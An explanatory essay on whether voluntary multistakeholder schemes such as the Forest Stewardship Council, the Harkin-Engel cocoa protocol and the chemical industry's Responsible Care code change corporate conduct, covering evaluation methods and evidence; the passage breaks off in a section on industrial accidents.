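# Do Voluntary Multistakeholder Initiatives Change Corporate Behavior? The Evidence and How to Judge It

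## What these initiatives are and what counts as a change in conduct

A multistakeholder initiative is a voluntary scheme in which companies and civil society groups, sometimes with governments, jointly set standards for company conduct and claim to check whether companies meet them. Examples include the Forest Stewardship Council (whose tree logo appears on timber and paper), Fairtrade International, the Fair Labor Association, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil and the United Nations Global Compact. Companies that join accept rules that no legislature has passed. Researchers have studied since about 2000 whether these companies then treat workers, forests and neighbors any differently.

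People use the term "multistakeholder initiative" loosely, for anything from a public-private partnership on an infrastructure project to a discussion forum. MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began in 2010 as a Harvard Law School project and spent a decade studying these schemes, uses a narrower, four-part definition. The scheme's main decision-making body must include members of more than one group (industry, civil society, government or the affected people). The scheme must set standards for its members, and those standards must apply in more than one country. The standards must also address or affect human rights, which MSI Integrity interprets broadly enough to include forestry and fishing. The definition doesn't require schemes to check compliance, but every scheme on the organization's list has some mechanism meant to assure the public that members comply, even if it is only a duty to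 report.

### Why they spread in the 1990s

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, dates the first documented voluntary sustainability scheme to the late 1920s and the first government-run one, Germany's Blue Angel environmental label, to 1979. In the 1990s, campaign groups began writing rules with the companies they had been campaigning against.

Forestry came first. Governments had tried and failed to agree a multilateral convention, so some environmentalists and timber traders turned to certification instead. *Notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott, 2021) is an insider's account of the consultations, from San Francisco in 1991 to Toronto in 1993, that led to the Forest Stewardship Council. In clothing, politicians played a large part, according to MSI Integrity's account as reported in *Too many initiatives, too little funding* (Ecotextile News). In that account, President Bill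 Clinton responded to fears about sweatshops by setting up the Apparel Industry Partnership instead of pursuing a law, and in 1998 the British minister Clare Short brought companies, unions and campaign groups together in the Ethical Trading Initiative.

The usual explanation for these initiatives is a "governance gap": companies had moved production across borders while law enforcement stayed national. MSI Integrity writes that the governments of producing countries often could not or would not act against abuses, and that the companies' home governments had created few ways to hold companies accountable for what happened abroad. Meanwhile, exposés of sweatshops and deforestation kept appearing. According to MSI Integrity's *Influence*, many people saw a joint voluntary code as a compromise between no regulation and mandatory regulation.

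This origin matters when measuring a code's effects. If a code took the place of a law that would otherwise have passed, whatever the law would have achieved must be subtracted from the code's benefits. Comparing members with non-members won't reveal this loss, because it affects both groups. But nobody can say with confidence that Congress would have passed a sweatshop law in the 1990s.

### How large the field is

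The most careful count is in MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which covers 40 international standard-setting schemes. The organization concluded that they had failed as a way to protect human rights, but its list is useful even to readers who disagree.

| Sector | Schemes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | 15 | Forest Stewardship Council, Marine Stewardship Council, Rainforest Alliance |
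| Mining and energy | 11 | Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance |
| Consumer goods | 7 | Fair Labor Association, Fair Wear Foundation, GoodWeave International |
| Industrials | 2 | International Code of Conduct for Private Security Providers |
| Consumer services | 1 | Global Sustainable Tourism Council |
| Technology | 1 | Global Network Initiative |
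| All industries | 3 | UN Global Compact, Global Reporting Initiative |

Three sectors hold 33 of the 40. Health care and financial services have no scheme of their own on the list.

The schemes operate in more than 170 countries and involve over 50 national governments and over 10,000 companies, including 13 of the world's 20 largest by revenue. These totals measure reach, and they count a company that sends the Global Compact a self-evaluation the same way as a plantation that admits outside auditors.

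Most of these initiatives started within a period of about fifteen years. The Marine Stewardship Council and the factory labor standard SA8000 date from 1997, the Global Compact and the Global Reporting Initiative from 2000, and the palm oil roundtable from 2004. Almost 40 initiatives existed by 2010. The pace then slowed. *The New Regulators* (2017), a survey of 45 initiatives by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, found only three that had started in the previous five years.

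The count is dated, as even the newer data run only to June 2019, according to MSI Integrity's *Standard-Setting MSIs*. MSI Integrity also dropped five of the original 45 schemes to match its later research. The count leaves out schemes that work in a single country, exist mainly for dialogue or have looser governance. MSI Integrity cites estimates that there are hundreds of those, possibly thousands.

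### The parts of a scheme

An initiative's standard states what its members promise, and the wording determines how much they have to do. De Bakker, Rasche and Ponte (2019), in *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, distinguish two types of initiative. Certification schemes, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, set rules that auditors can check at a production site. Principle-based schemes, such as the Global Compact, ask companies to sign up to broad values and give them ways to report their performance. Of the 293 academic articles in their review, 229 dealt with certification schemes, 54 with principle-based schemes and 10 with both, so researchers know much less about principle-based schemes.

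Even a detailed standard can require little of members. MSI Integrity reviewed the pay rules of eight prominent supply-chain schemes. More than half mentioned or loosely encouraged a living or fair wage, but only one required members to pay a living wage within a fixed period.

The membership rule determines who joins and how far the obligation extends. The member may be a brand that is responsible for factories it does not own, or the farm or mine itself. In the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, governments join too. Many obligations cover only part of the supply chain. MSI Integrity examined seven certification schemes and found that a certified product could still involve serious abuses at later stages such as washing, packing and shipping.

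Monitoring is how a scheme finds out whether members comply. In factories, schemes typically use social audits, which are short inspections of a workplace against a labor code, usually by a private firm that the factory or its buyer pays. In certification, the auditor also formally states that a site or product meets the standard, and the company can usually then use a label or make a sales claim. In the 2017 survey, MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center found that 41 of 45 schemes evaluated their members, and that 38 of those 41 required an outside party to do it. Only 15 of the 41 required the results to be published.

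Thirty-five of the 45 schemes could sanction members that broke the rules, typically by suspending or expelling them. But nine of those 35 either did not require members to be evaluated or did not require a written report of the evaluation, and it is hard to see what would trigger a suspension in those schemes.

The last part is the grievance mechanism, which lets people harmed by a member company complain to the scheme. It is meant to provide remedy, which means putting the harm right for the person who suffered it, for example through reinstatement, back pay, compensation or the return of land. The 2017 survey found a complaints process in 18 of 45 schemes (40 percent). In the 2020 report, 27 of 40 had one. Some of that rise may come from changes in which schemes were included and in what the researchers counted.

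These figures show only whether a scheme has each part. The 2017 researchers worked from the schemes' own websites and did not test whether anyone used the power to suspend or whether the audits were any good. A scheme can have all five parts on paper and change nothing, and a scheme without them might still change conduct.

### Three neighboring types

Companies write and run industry-only codes without outside groups. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental program, is a well-known example. The boundary between these codes and multistakeholder initiatives is blurry, since industry held at least four times as many seats on the governing body as any other group in three of the 45 schemes just described.

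In a government-run voluntary program, such as the Blue Angel, a public agency writes the rules and firms choose whether to join. Firms know that the state could also legislate. The threat of legislation is one form of legal backstop, which is a law, contract or credible prospect of regulation that exposes firms to serious consequences if they break a voluntary promise.

The third related arrangement is a private agreement that someone can enforce in arbitration or in court. Companies choose whether to sign, but once they do, they have contractual duties, often to trade unions or workers' organizations. The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety is the best-known example. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose Press Kit FAQ* treats worker-designed agreements with enforceable standards as an alternative to multistakeholder initiatives. The distinction is sound because a member of an ordinary initiative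 can usually leave if it dislikes a ruling.

Evidence on all four types helps in judging any one of them, because they differ in features whose effects researchers can compare. The OECD's *Sustainability initiatives for responsible business conduct* lists 18 such features. Four matter most for conduct: who wrote the rules, who checks compliance, who sees the results and what happens after a breach. If ordinary audits leave fire exits locked and an enforceable agreement gets them opened, that suggests enforceability matters, although the two arrangements may also differ in money, timing and public attention.

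### From promise to outcome

A company can respond to a scheme by making a promise, writing a policy, and then changing its practice, which can alter outcomes for people or nature. Success at one of these four stages does not guarantee success at the next.

Suppose workers at a shirt factory sew 70 hours a week. The factory's largest buyer belongs to a scheme that caps the week at 60 hours, and the owner promises to comply by signing the scheme's code. The managers then turn that promise into a policy by writing the cap into their handbook, posting it by the time clock and training the supervisors. An auditor who checked only documents would be satisfied at this point.

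Then an order runs late, and supervisors clock everyone out at six but keep them at the machines until eight. The records now show 60 hours a week, but the workers still do 70, so the policy has not changed practice.

Suppose instead that the managers mean it. They hire more people, plan orders better and cut the actual working week to 58 hours, so practice has changed. But the factory pays by the piece and has kept its rates the same, so each worker sews fewer shirts and takes home about a sixth less. The workers are better rested but poorer, and some can no longer cover the rent. Whether the outcome has improved depends on what the scheme was for, and a fair evaluator would have to ask the workers.

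Strictly, a change in conduct is a change at the third point, in practice. Signatures and handbooks are evidence that such a change may be coming. Conduct matters because of its outcomes, but outcomes also depend on things the company does not control, such as food prices or drought. Schemes tend to report measures that are even less direct than signatures and handbooks. MSI Integrity criticizes them for presenting growth, such as the number of factories audited or countries covered, as impact. Of the 20 oldest schemes in its database, only five had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effect on the people they were meant to protect.

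### Five ways to misread the evidence

The same factory serves to define the terms that recur in this field.

*Additionality* is the part of a change in conduct that would not have happened without the scheme. Suppose the factory's working week fell from 70 hours to 58, while the week at similar nearby factories that never joined fell from 70 to 62 because labor inspectors had begun to issue fines. If the factory would have made the same cut as its neighbors without the scheme, eight of the twelve hours would have been cut anyway and four are additional. The neighbors are the *comparison group*, the similar firms, factories or land outside the scheme that researchers use to estimate what members would have done without it.

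A *selection effect* is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined but is mistaken for an effect of the scheme. If the factory was already running a 60-hour week when it signed, a researcher who visited only afterwards would find that its week was much shorter than the 70 hours at neighboring factories, and might credit the code for a difference that good management had produced years earlier. Selection can also make a scheme's effect look smaller than it is, if firms with bad records join to protect their reputations.

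*Symbolic adoption* means signing a code or publishing a policy without changing the practice it describes, as in the example of the falsified time clock.

*Leakage* is harm that moves to places, suppliers or buyers outside the scheme instead of stopping. If the factory keeps to its 58 hours by sending rush orders to an unregistered workshop where people work 75, its figures are accurate, but total overwork may not have fallen.

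*Free riding* is benefiting from a scheme's reputation without paying to meet its standard. A member that still runs a 70-hour week shows buyers the same certificate as one that meets the standard, and can undercut it on price. If enough members do this, the compliant ones lose their reason to stay.

### The questions an evaluator must answer

Some of these questions can sink a favorable verdict early. A pledge too vague to fail, for instance, leaves nothing to measure. They run roughly in this order:

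1. What exactly did the companies promise, by what date, and did they meet their own target?
2. How did members do against similar firms that stayed out?
3. Could the audits have found the violations that mattered most? If they could not, a clean audit record is no evidence of clean practice.
4. Did the harm itself fall, measured independently of the scheme's own records, and did any of it move elsewhere? The answer may change when nearly all the buyers in an industry take part.
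5. What happened to companies that broke the rules, and could anyone outside the company force it to comply?
6. Who controls the scheme's rules, money and decisions? When the companies under scrutiny do, the term is *capture*.
7. Did people who were harmed get a remedy?
8. Across many schemes, which features go together with real changes in practice?
9. Does the answer carry over to a new field? AI developers have signed voluntary safety pledges of their own, and the test there is the same: first whether they kept them, then whether the older record gives any reason to expect that they will.

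## Testing a pledge against its own deadline: child labor in cocoa

Before comparing a scheme's members with outsiders, an evaluator can check whether the members kept their own promises. This requires recording who promised what, by what date, and how it would be measured. The chocolate industry's pledge on child labor suits this test because the industry set deadlines, missed them, and renewed the pledge in different terms each time.

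### The label that Congress did not pass

In June 2001 the Knight Ridder newspapers reported child slavery on the cocoa farms of Côte d'Ivoire, which exported more than 40 percent of the world's supply. Eliot Engel, a congressman from New York, responded with an amendment to a spending bill. The House easily passed the amendment, which would have given the Food and Drug Administration $250,000 and a year to design a label for chocolate made without child slave labor.

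In *Ending the Worst Forms of Child Labor and Forced Labor* (2002), Senator Harkin, who had taken up the matter, told his colleagues about the bargaining that followed. The agency and the chocolate companies objected that the label was impossible. Harkin called the companies to a meeting in July 2001 and reminded them that US law already banned imports made with forced child labor. He and Senator Herbert Kohl also warned that they might offer their own amendment. To avoid legislation, the industry had to commit to a plan with set dates and involve unions, campaign groups and governments in it.

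The industry did so, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the agreement was part of the reason nobody introduced a Senate companion to Engel's bill. That bill had already passed one chamber, whereas it is hard to say which law the voluntary codes on sweatshops displaced. The bill might have achieved little, though, because nobody could honestly have applied its label.

The agreement, known as the Harkin-Engel Protocol, dates from September 19, 2001. Two industry bodies, the Chocolate Manufacturers Association and the World Cocoa Foundation, signed it and committed "all of our members". The lawmakers, the Ivorian ambassador, an official of the International Labour Organization (ILO) and several campaigners signed as witnesses. Eight company executives, including those of Hershey, Mars and Nestlé's American chocolate business, stated only their personal support. No company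 accepted a target for the cocoa it bought, and the Protocol contains no penalty for missing a deadline.

The Protocol had six steps. The first five called for a public acknowledgment of the problem, advisory groups, a joint statement, a memorandum of cooperation and a foundation, all by July 2002. The industry could complete these through meetings and agreements. The sixth required the industry and its partners to "develop and implement" standards by July 1, 2005 for publicly certifying that cocoa had been grown or processed without *any* of the worst forms of child labor.

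By the deadline, the industry had completed the first five steps and was running pilots for the sixth. Counting completed steps would give a score of five out of six, but the sixth was the only step that required anyone to establish how the cocoa in a chocolate bar had been grown.

### What "certification" came to mean

Harkin expected the system to take consumers "99 percent of the way" toward chocolate with a reliable label. He reported that ILO officials and some company representatives thought a labeling system could be achieved in three to five years. Before the deadline, the industry promised to finish the standards on time and issue a first certification report in early 2006, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chocolate/Cocoa Industry Provides Progress Report on Responsible Cocoa Farming*.

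On the day of the deadline, Harkin and Engel (2005) and the industry announced in *Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel* that it would "not be fully met". The new goal was a certification system covering half of the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana by July 2008, on the way to full coverage. The industry said it would spend more than $5 million a year on certification and on programs for the region's more than 1.5 million cocoa-farming families, or about $3.30 per family per year.

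Three years later, the definition of certification had changed. *Joint Statement from U.S. Senator Tom Harkin, Representative Eliot Engel* (Harkin and Engel, 2008), again written with the industry, described certification as surveys, conducted by the two governments and partly funded by the industry, that would report how common unacceptable labor practices were. It stated that this was "not the same as product certification". Under the new definition, the industry could point to finished data collection in areas producing at least half of each country's cocoa, although independent verification would take until the end of the year. The next deadline, for a verified process across both countries' whole cocoa sectors, was the end of 2010.

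This kind of "certification" succeeds if the survey is accurate, even if it finds a million children in hazardous work and none of them stop working.

The next day, the International Labor Rights Forum (2008) wrote to Harkin that the industry's concept certified neither a process nor a product and gave consumers no assurance. Common Dreams' *Tainted Love* (2008) fairly criticized manufacturers for redefining certification as data collection. It also accused the industry, unfairly, of having promised to end only half of all slavery. The 50 percent was the share of the cocoa-growing area that the system would cover.

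There is a reasonable case for the surveys, because a government needs a sector-wide picture to decide where to build schools or send inspectors, and a label on one company's chocolate covers only that company's suppliers. But the industry still called the surveys "certification", although they did not show what the Protocol had promised to certify, that cocoa was grown without the worst forms of child labor.

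The industry missed the 2010 deadline too. An oversight report by Tulane University, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Oversight of public and private initiatives*, credited the Protocol with catalyzing action but found the industry "still far from" sector-wide certification.

By then the parties had changed the promise again. In the *Declaration of Joint Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* (2010), the US Department of Labor committed $10 million and the industry $7 million in new money over five years, with a possible further $3 million. Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana joined as full parties. The accompanying *Framework of Action to Support Implementation of the Harkin-Engel Protocol* set a goal of reducing the worst forms of child labor in the two countries' cocoa sectors by 70 percent "in aggregate" by 2020.

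| Year of promise | What was to exist by the deadline | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Industry-wide standards certifying cocoa free of any of the worst forms of child labor | July 2005 | Pilot projects only |
| 2005 | A certification system covering half the cocoa areas of two countries | July 2008 | Survey data collected; verification unfinished |
| 2008 | Verified surveys across both countries' whole cocoa sectors | End of 2010 | "Still far from" the target |
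| 2010 | 70 percent less of the worst forms of child labor, through joint efforts | 2020 | 1.56 million children in cocoa child labor in 2018–19 |

The last of the four promises was in one respect the best, because it concerned the children themselves rather than a system for counting them. It was also weaker than the first, which had promised to end all the child labor it covered. The last promise allowed 30 percent of an unstated starting level to remain, and it made the industry's obligation a joint one, so each party could later blame the others.

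### What the surveys counted

The Protocol took its definition of the worst forms of child labor from ILO Convention 182, which includes slavery, trafficking, and work likely to harm a child's health or safety. Nearly all the cases measured on cocoa farms involve harmful work rather than slavery or trafficking. Children carry heavy loads, use sharp tools, handle farm chemicals, or work long hours or at night, most often for their own families.

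The two cases differ greatly in frequency. In a separate study of forced labor, Tulane University and Walk Free Foundation (2020) estimated 3.3 victims per 1,000 cocoa workers in Ghana's medium and high cocoa-growing areas. It is a mistake to quote the large child labor totals as a count of slaves. A company also does not meet the 2010 goal just by showing that it has no slaves in its supply chain.

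Tulane ran the 2008–09 and 2013–14 survey rounds for the US Department of Labor. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, ran the 2018–19 round, interviewing farm households in the cocoa-growing areas of both countries. NORC estimated that 1.56 million children were in cocoa-related child labor and that about 1.48 million of them, or 95 percent, were doing hazardous work (ConfectioneryNews, *NORC final report released*, 2020).

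*A systematic review of the impacts of voluntary sustainability standards* (Romano, Demaria and Carbone, 2026), which covers cocoa certification, gives the same total of 1.56 million children but puts the share in hazardous work at 51 percent rather than NORC's 95 percent. That would mean roughly 800,000 children, nearly 700,000 fewer than NORC estimated. NORC's figure is the one to use for the survey's results.

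ConfectioneryNews compared the new total of 1.56 million children with the 2.1 million of 2013–14. Taken at face value, that is a fall of 26 percent. A 70 percent cut from 2.1 million would have left 630,000 children, so the actual number was about two and a half times the target. Meeting the target by 2020 would have required another 60 percent drop within about a year. For 1.56 million to represent a 70 percent reduction, the starting number would have to have been 5.2 million, and no survey had found anything close to that.

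Even the 26 percent figure is too generous, because NORC warned against comparing the two counts. Researchers estimate each count by multiplying the share of sampled children who do hazardous work by the estimated number of children in households like theirs. If a later team draws its sample from a different list of villages, the total can change by hundreds of thousands even if nothing has changed on the farms.

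NORC therefore relied on prevalence, the share of children in farming households who did child labor in cocoa production. Prevalence rose from 31 percent in 2008–09 to 45 percent in 2018–19. The pledged 70 percent reduction would have lowered it to about 9 percent.

The industry and the two governments objected to comparisons between rounds whose samples differed. They also pointed to the growth of the crop. This second objection had some merit, because cocoa output rose by 62 percent over the decade, while the prevalence of child labor rose by 45 percent in relative terms. If the number of children in these households had stayed constant, child labor per ton of cocoa would have fallen by about a tenth. But nobody had promised to reduce child labor per ton, and the companies that bought the extra cocoa had little basis for treating its growth as an external factor.

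The growth in output matters more for judging whether the industry's programs had any effect. Child labor might have risen further without them, so the missed target shows that the parties failed to deliver what they announced, but not that the programs did nothing.

### Children found and children who stopped

The International Cocoa Initiative, the foundation created under the Protocol, promotes a method that companies now use widely. A monitor, often someone from the village, visits cocoa households, asks about children's work and records those doing hazardous tasks. The family may then get school supplies, a birth certificate for enrollment or help with income, and the monitor returns later to see whether the child has stopped.

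Research by the initiative found that these systems could reduce child labor by 50 percent among the children they identify, and Confectionery Production's *NORC study on child labour in Ghana and Ivory Coast cocoa production* reported that NORC's findings were consistent with this. The figure leaves out children the systems don't identify. If 1,000 children in a district do hazardous work, a company's system might reach farms where 400 of them live, identify 200, and find that 100 of those have stopped by the next visit. The company could truthfully report a 50 percent success rate even though hazardous work in the district had fallen by only 10 percent.

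Based on the same figure, even if monitors reached every farm and found every working child, the number would fall by only half, short of the promised 70 percent.

The number of children recorded as having "stopped" can also overstate a company's effect. A boy who turns 18 between visits leaves the count without any help from the company. A family may tell the monitor what the buyer of its cocoa wants to hear, or the second visit may fall outside the harvest. A younger sister may take over the heavy loads, which is leakage within the household. Checking for these problems requires unannounced visits in the same season and a comparison group that monitors visit but that gets support later. Companies should publish four numbers together: the estimated children at risk, those the system reached, those it identified, and those who had stopped at two or more consecutive visits.

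NORC also studied the effect of the industry's wider programs, which included awareness campaigns, school buildings, livelihood support for women and village child protection committees. It found less hazardous child labor where communities had received several kinds of support. This is the most encouraging result in the cocoa record, and it makes sense, because even a family that can afford to hire a worker needs a school for its children.

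The study's findings call for some caution. The World Cocoa Foundation paid for the study, as the International Cocoa Initiative's *Assessment of effectiveness of cocoa industry interventions in reducing child labor* acknowledges. Companies had also chosen where to work, and a village with an organized cooperative and a passable road is easier to serve and likely to do better even without help. The initiative's scale was also limited. By 2008 it was working in 223 communities across the two countries, with nearly $10 million that the industry had provided since 2002.

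### Labels and prices

Outside schemes such as Rainforest Alliance and Fairtrade did bring product labels to cocoa. Romano and colleagues report that sustainability labels cover between a third and a half of world production. Their source is the 2025 *Cocoa Barometer*, a review of the sector by campaign groups.

Their own review covers 45 studies. Farmers who joined these schemes earned modestly more, mainly from higher yields and less from price premiums. Access to education and training improved slightly, but child labor persisted. Because the studies differ in place and method, they don't prove that certification has no effect on child labor. They do show that certification can't guarantee that no child harvested the beans, which is roughly the assurance the Protocol was meant to provide in 2001. Certifiers depend on brief inspections by outside auditors, and child labor is easy to hide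 for a day.

Poverty limits all of these methods. Tulane University and Walk Free Foundation found that the clear majority of cocoa workers did not earn a living wage and that households had very little capacity to hire adults. Cocoa futures passed $12,000 a ton in April 2024, but Romano and colleagues write that little of the gain reached farmers, whose harvests were failing and whose costs had risen. They put average earnings at $0.84 a day in Ghana and $0.50 in Côte d'Ivoire. Higher prices could either reduce or increase child labor, because better-paid parents can hire help, but a more valuable crop also makes a child's extra hour of picking worth more.

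### Trying to attach liability

Breaking the Protocol carried no penalty, so some former child workers turned to other laws. In *Nestlé USA v. Doe*, six Malians who said they had been trafficked to Ivorian cocoa farms sued Nestlé's American company and Cargill under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 2021 because the alleged abuse had taken place abroad, and general corporate decisions made in the United States were not enough to bring it under the statute.

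A second group of Malians sued seven cocoa and chocolate companies under a modern anti-trafficking law in *Coubaly v. Cargill*. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs had not plausibly connected the companies to the farms where they had worked.

Neither court found the abuse allegations false, and neither ruled on the Protocol. But the second decision is relevant to the Protocol. To certify a product as free of child labor, a company has to know which farms its beans came from. The system that the industry promised for 2005 and never built would therefore have produced much the same kind of record that the plaintiffs lacked.

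EU law may force companies to do some of that tracing. Its deforestation rules cover cocoa and require importers to locate the plots where it grew. A separate ban on products made with forced labor is due to apply from December 2027. That ban would cover cases like the trafficked boy's, but not most of the 1.48 million children, who work for their families and are not forced in the legal sense.

### Writing a pledge that can fail

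Unlike many corporate pledges, the 2010 goal has a number and a date, but people still argued over whether child labor had gone up or down. Most of that argument was avoidable. The American Institutes for Research's *Progress Indicator Report* explains that the US Department of Labor had to contract a research organization to identify and develop indicators of progress. The table shows the sentence that states the 2010 goal and what its drafters could have written instead.

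| Question | Wording of the 2010 goal | A version that anyone could check |
|---|---|---|
| Who must deliver? | "Key stakeholders", jointly | Each named company, for all farms that supply it; each government, for its own services |
| What counts? | The worst forms of child labor under ILO Convention 182 | Children aged 5 to 17 doing any task on a fixed list of hazardous cocoa work, with forced labor reported separately |
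| Number or share? | "In aggregate" | The share of children in cocoa-growing farm households, with the total number alongside |
| Starting from what? | No year given | The 2008–09 survey |
| How will anyone know? | No method given | The same questions and sampling method each round, run by a team that the companies do not choose |
| By when? | 2020 | The 2019–20 harvest, with a halfway target for 2014–15 |

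The Declaration doesn't specify what happens if the target is missed, so a drafter would still have to add that. One option would have been a fixed payment into a fund for the children's schooling. The companies might well have refused to sign on those terms, but a refusal in 2010 would have been more informative than the ten years of waiting that followed.

An evaluator who inherits a vague pledge can fill in the same table after the fact. If the wording allows several readings, the test should start with the one most favorable to the company. In cocoa, that reading is the raw comparison of 2.1 million with 1.56 million, and the pledge fails even on that basis.

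## Comparing members with similar non-members

The cocoa industry missed its target, but child labor might have risen further without the industry's programs. When a pledge seems to succeed, it is also unclear what would have happened without it. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members of the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, and sulfur oxide emissions relative to output by 39 percent. The association's environmental program may have produced these cuts, but cleaner fuel or a regulation that binds every chemical plant in the country could have too. The figures cover only members, and separating these explanations requires data on non-members.

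Member-only totals also depend on which facilities report. In the American Chemistry Council's 2024 edition of the same fact sheet, emissions of hazardous air pollutants were 2 percent higher than in 2017, but 14 percent more facilities reported them, so emissions per reporting facility fell by about a tenth.

### An invented scheme that does nothing

Suppose a clean-air scheme opens in 2015 and the larger chemical companies join. A regulator has measured every plant since 2010.

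| Average emissions per plant, in tons | 2010 | 2015 (scheme opens) | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |
| Non-members | 700 | 600 | 500 |

A careful analyst would credit the scheme with only 100 of the 200 tons that members cut after 2015, because non-members cut 100 tons without joining any scheme.

In the five years before the scheme, members cut 200 tons and non-members 100, and each group cut the same amount again during the scheme. Members were already improving twice as fast, perhaps because they were replacing old equipment. Their lead stayed at 100 tons, so the scheme added nothing.

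Even this verdict assumes that members would have kept up their old pace without the scheme. If they had finished the easy work by 2015 and were about to slow down, the scheme may have prevented the slowdown, and the calculation would not include that effect. Every estimate of additionality depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers commonly make this guess in one of three ways, each with its own weaknesses.

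### Matching, difference-in-differences and instruments

*Matching* pairs each member with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, such as sales, products and emissions, before it joined. The researcher then compares the pairs and ignores all other companies. This works if the records contain everything that affects both the decision to join and the later outcome. They rarely do, because factors such as how much a plant manager cares about pollution aren't recorded. Warning signs include pairs that were already diverging before the member joined and an estimate that changes a lot when the researcher matches on one more characteristic.

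*Difference-in-differences* takes the members' change after joining and subtracts the non-members' change over the same years. This removes any fixed gap between the groups, such as members having started out dirtier, and anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. But it assumes that without the scheme both groups would have changed by the same amount. In the invented example they would not have, so the method produced an estimate of 100 tons for a scheme that had no effect. Such a difference in trends shows in the years before joining, so a good study reports several of them. Similar trends in those years support the assumption but don't prove it, since a company may join in the same year that it hires managers who would have cleaned up anyway.

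*Instrumental variables*, the least intuitive method, rely on a factor that pushes some companies into the scheme and affects the outcome only through membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* illustrates this with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining a pollution program becomes cheaper for the company as a whole. If Dow joins as a result, its Louisiana plant belongs to a member for reasons unrelated to that plant's own location.

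Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 percent of companies with a plant under such pressure join, compared with 30 percent of other companies, and that the pressured companies' remaining plants emit 4 tons less on average than other companies' plants. If the pressure affects those remaining plants only by making their owners join, the whole 4-ton difference comes from the extra 20 percent of plants in the scheme. Membership therefore cuts emissions by 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 tons per plant.

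The assumption fails if Dow's engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey at the Louisiana plant, because that plant would then get cleaner with or without the scheme. Researchers can check whether several instruments give consistent answers, although instruments that share a flaw will do so too. They can also test whether the instrument affects membership strongly enough. If it barely affects membership, they are dividing by a number close to zero, so a small error in the data produces a huge estimated effect.

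### Responsible Care: what the code did to pollution

Researchers have used all three methods to study Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own code, for which the data are unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency has collected toxic emissions figures for individual plants, from both members and non-members, since 1987, before the code began in October 1989.

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent over the decade. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the industry's trade association made its code a condition of membership. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no emissions level. Its pollution section called for "ongoing reduction", which a company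 could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress, and the association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of a given size and line of business, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

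Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Because of this selection effect, comparing members with non-members at a single point in time would have wrongly attributed pollution that predated the code to the code itself.

King and Lenox therefore looked at improvement from year to year. Members improved more slowly than non-members, even after allowing for size, public visibility and starting emissions. They then controlled for every fixed difference between companies, so the estimate depended only on companies that joined or quit during the study. It still showed slower improvement among members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the code did harm, but more confident that it did not help. Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half,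 so many members could truthfully have advertised large cuts.

Their explanation is free riding. Companies that pollute heavily gain most from the good reputation that membership gives, so they join, and as members they face less outside pressure and no inspection. Lenox (2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*) adds that when a company fails to regulate itself, much of the harm often falls on its industry as a whole. King and Lenox contrast industries with fishing villages, which often do regulate themselves. Villagers who overfish lose their own catch, whereas a trade association worried about its reputation can try to improve public perception without reducing pollution.

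King and Lenox also found that non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept to their earlier pace. They suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, by drawing critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, the code influenced the comparison group too, and comparing the two groups understates its effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, extended the data to 3,278 plants and the years 1988 to 2001, and used instrumental variables to address selection. They estimated that plants whose owners took part emitted 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Emissions across the sample were falling by 4 percent a year, so the difference equals about three and a half years of reductions.

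Some of the instruments were characteristics of a company's other plants, as in the Dow illustration. Another was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before 1989, when membership carried no environmental duties under the code. This one is more doubtful, because companies that paid for a chemical lobby in the 1980s may have differed from the rest in lasting ways.

The headline estimate of the harm is uncertain. In the working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured emissions per employee, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could not distinguish the average effect from zero, with a range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. A simple regression on the same data had put the increase at about 20 percent, but correcting for selection reduced it to between 3 and 5 percent. Most of the apparent increase was therefore due to which companies had joined. There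 is good evidence that the early code did not reduce pollution by much, if at all, but estimates of whether it increased pollution depend on the sample and the measure.

The emissions figures also come from the companies themselves. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Their fixed-effects model corrects for this if members were always more careful, but not if joining made them more careful, because better reporting would then look like rising pollution.

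### Fewer accidents, and then outside auditors

The same two economists found a much better result when they looked at accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they again used instrumental variables and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. Matching gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save an estimated $180 million a year.

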